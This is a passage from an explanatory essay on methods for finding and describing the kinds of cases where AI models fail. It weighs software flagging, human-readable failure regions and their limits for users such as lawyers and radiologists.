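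Software could flag every clause with two or more exception words for the lawyer. In an earlier calculation, that rule caught 80% of the region's clauses and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, which led to 86.5 errors in 1,000 cases. If she had to apply the rule herself and remembered it only half the time, both rates would halve, and she would make about 96 errors. Software would prevent the errors caused by forgetting the rule, but the rule would still miss some of the region's clauses and wrongly flag others.

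Lai and colleagues tested only keywords, which a comment either contains or doesn't. Software can't apply a vague rule such as "complex clauses" until somebody decides what it means. A developer could train a model on people's judgements, but where those people disagreed, some users would disagree with the model's classification too. Users would see only whether a case was flagged, not that it was borderline.

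A sorting model may also have trouble with the same cases as the AI it guards against. Suppose the sorting model flags 70 of the region's 100 clauses and raises no false alarms. The lawyer makes 77 errors in total if the 30 missed clauses are a random selection, but 89 if the assistant has misread all 30.

Of these remedies, only software can directly use some hidden features. A hospital's system could look up which scanner took an X-ray and warn the radiologist, who could not tell from the film. The system can't look up a feature that nobody recorded, and it can't pick out untreated collapsed lungs without first diagnosing them. The experiments with marked cases also showed that a correct warning is of little use to someone who has no better answer than the AI's.

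### Finding only regions that people can describe

IntegrAI and similar methods first group the cases on which an AI fails, then try to describe each group in words. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do the second step. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs in which an AI often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each group, they described the kind of photograph on which the AI seemed to fail. The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description and measured the AI's accuracy on them.

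Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs to test, 51% named a kind of photograph on which the AI was at least 20 percentage points less accurate than usual for that object. The figure was 73% for groups made by an algorithm called DOMINO, 49% for those made by another called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Three people saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

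A description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms tend to select errors. If an algorithm picks out the snowy photographs that an AI got wrong and leaves out those the AI got right, a person will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the AI fails in snow.

Some descriptions also depended on knowing the answer, as the warning about collapsed lungs did. For one group, all three people wrote that the AI had trouble with broccoli on pizza, but a user has to find the broccoli to know the warning applies.

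More recent methods start with the words used to describe a region. *HiBug2* (2025) generates visual attributes relevant to the task, then searches for combinations of them on which the AI often fails. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) restricts the search to features chosen in advance, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds regions from concepts that people can read and that the AI itself uses. The description then defines the region, so it can't leave out information about the region the way IntegrAI's "uncongested highway" did.

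This approach would let developers exclude features that users can't check. For example, they could leave out the scanner and the diagnosis, and search only among features a radiologist can see before reading the film. But the AI would still fail on the cases that the excluded features explain, and users might take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

Attributes that sound clear can still be hard to apply. A model usually labels which photographs are "crowded", and users may disagree with its labels. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a person says whether selected cases belong to a region while the algorithm is still searching for it. This ensures that at least one person can recognise the region's members, but others might not agree with her.

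A simple method may sometimes be enough. Stringham and colleagues gave a language model the questions that GPT-3.5-turbo had answered wrongly and asked what they had in common. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely a description resembles the subject's real name, its descriptions averaged 4.47 for the five weak maths subjects, compared with 2.40 for IntegrAI. They scored 3.50 for the two health subjects. These scores don't measure whether people can apply the descriptions.

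Most of the evidence for the newer methods likewise concerns whether they find real errors. CB-SLICE recovered failures that researchers already knew about and found others. The user study for *CLEAR* (2025), a tool that summarises a language model's recurring errors, included questions about how much people trusted its output. But people's confidence is a poor substitute for the sorting test, since the people who studied paintings misjudged how best to study them.

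Even clear failure regions can be too numerous to teach. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports 247,430 failure regions for one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some are as simple as requests for a screwdriver, which a user could easily recognise, but nobody could learn the whole list. A developer could teach users the few regions with the highest coverage and have software check requests against the rest.

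The list would still be incomplete, because a method can't find a failure that its test data doesn't contain. *GH-ESD* (2025), which tests hypotheses about where an image model fails, acknowledges this limit and suggests using more human expertise. Experts might think of situations missing from the data, but they can't describe a region whose defining feature nobody has noticed. If a developer knows that an AI fails on some X-rays but not what those X-rays have in common, the remaining options are to repair the AI or to have someone read the X-rays without it.
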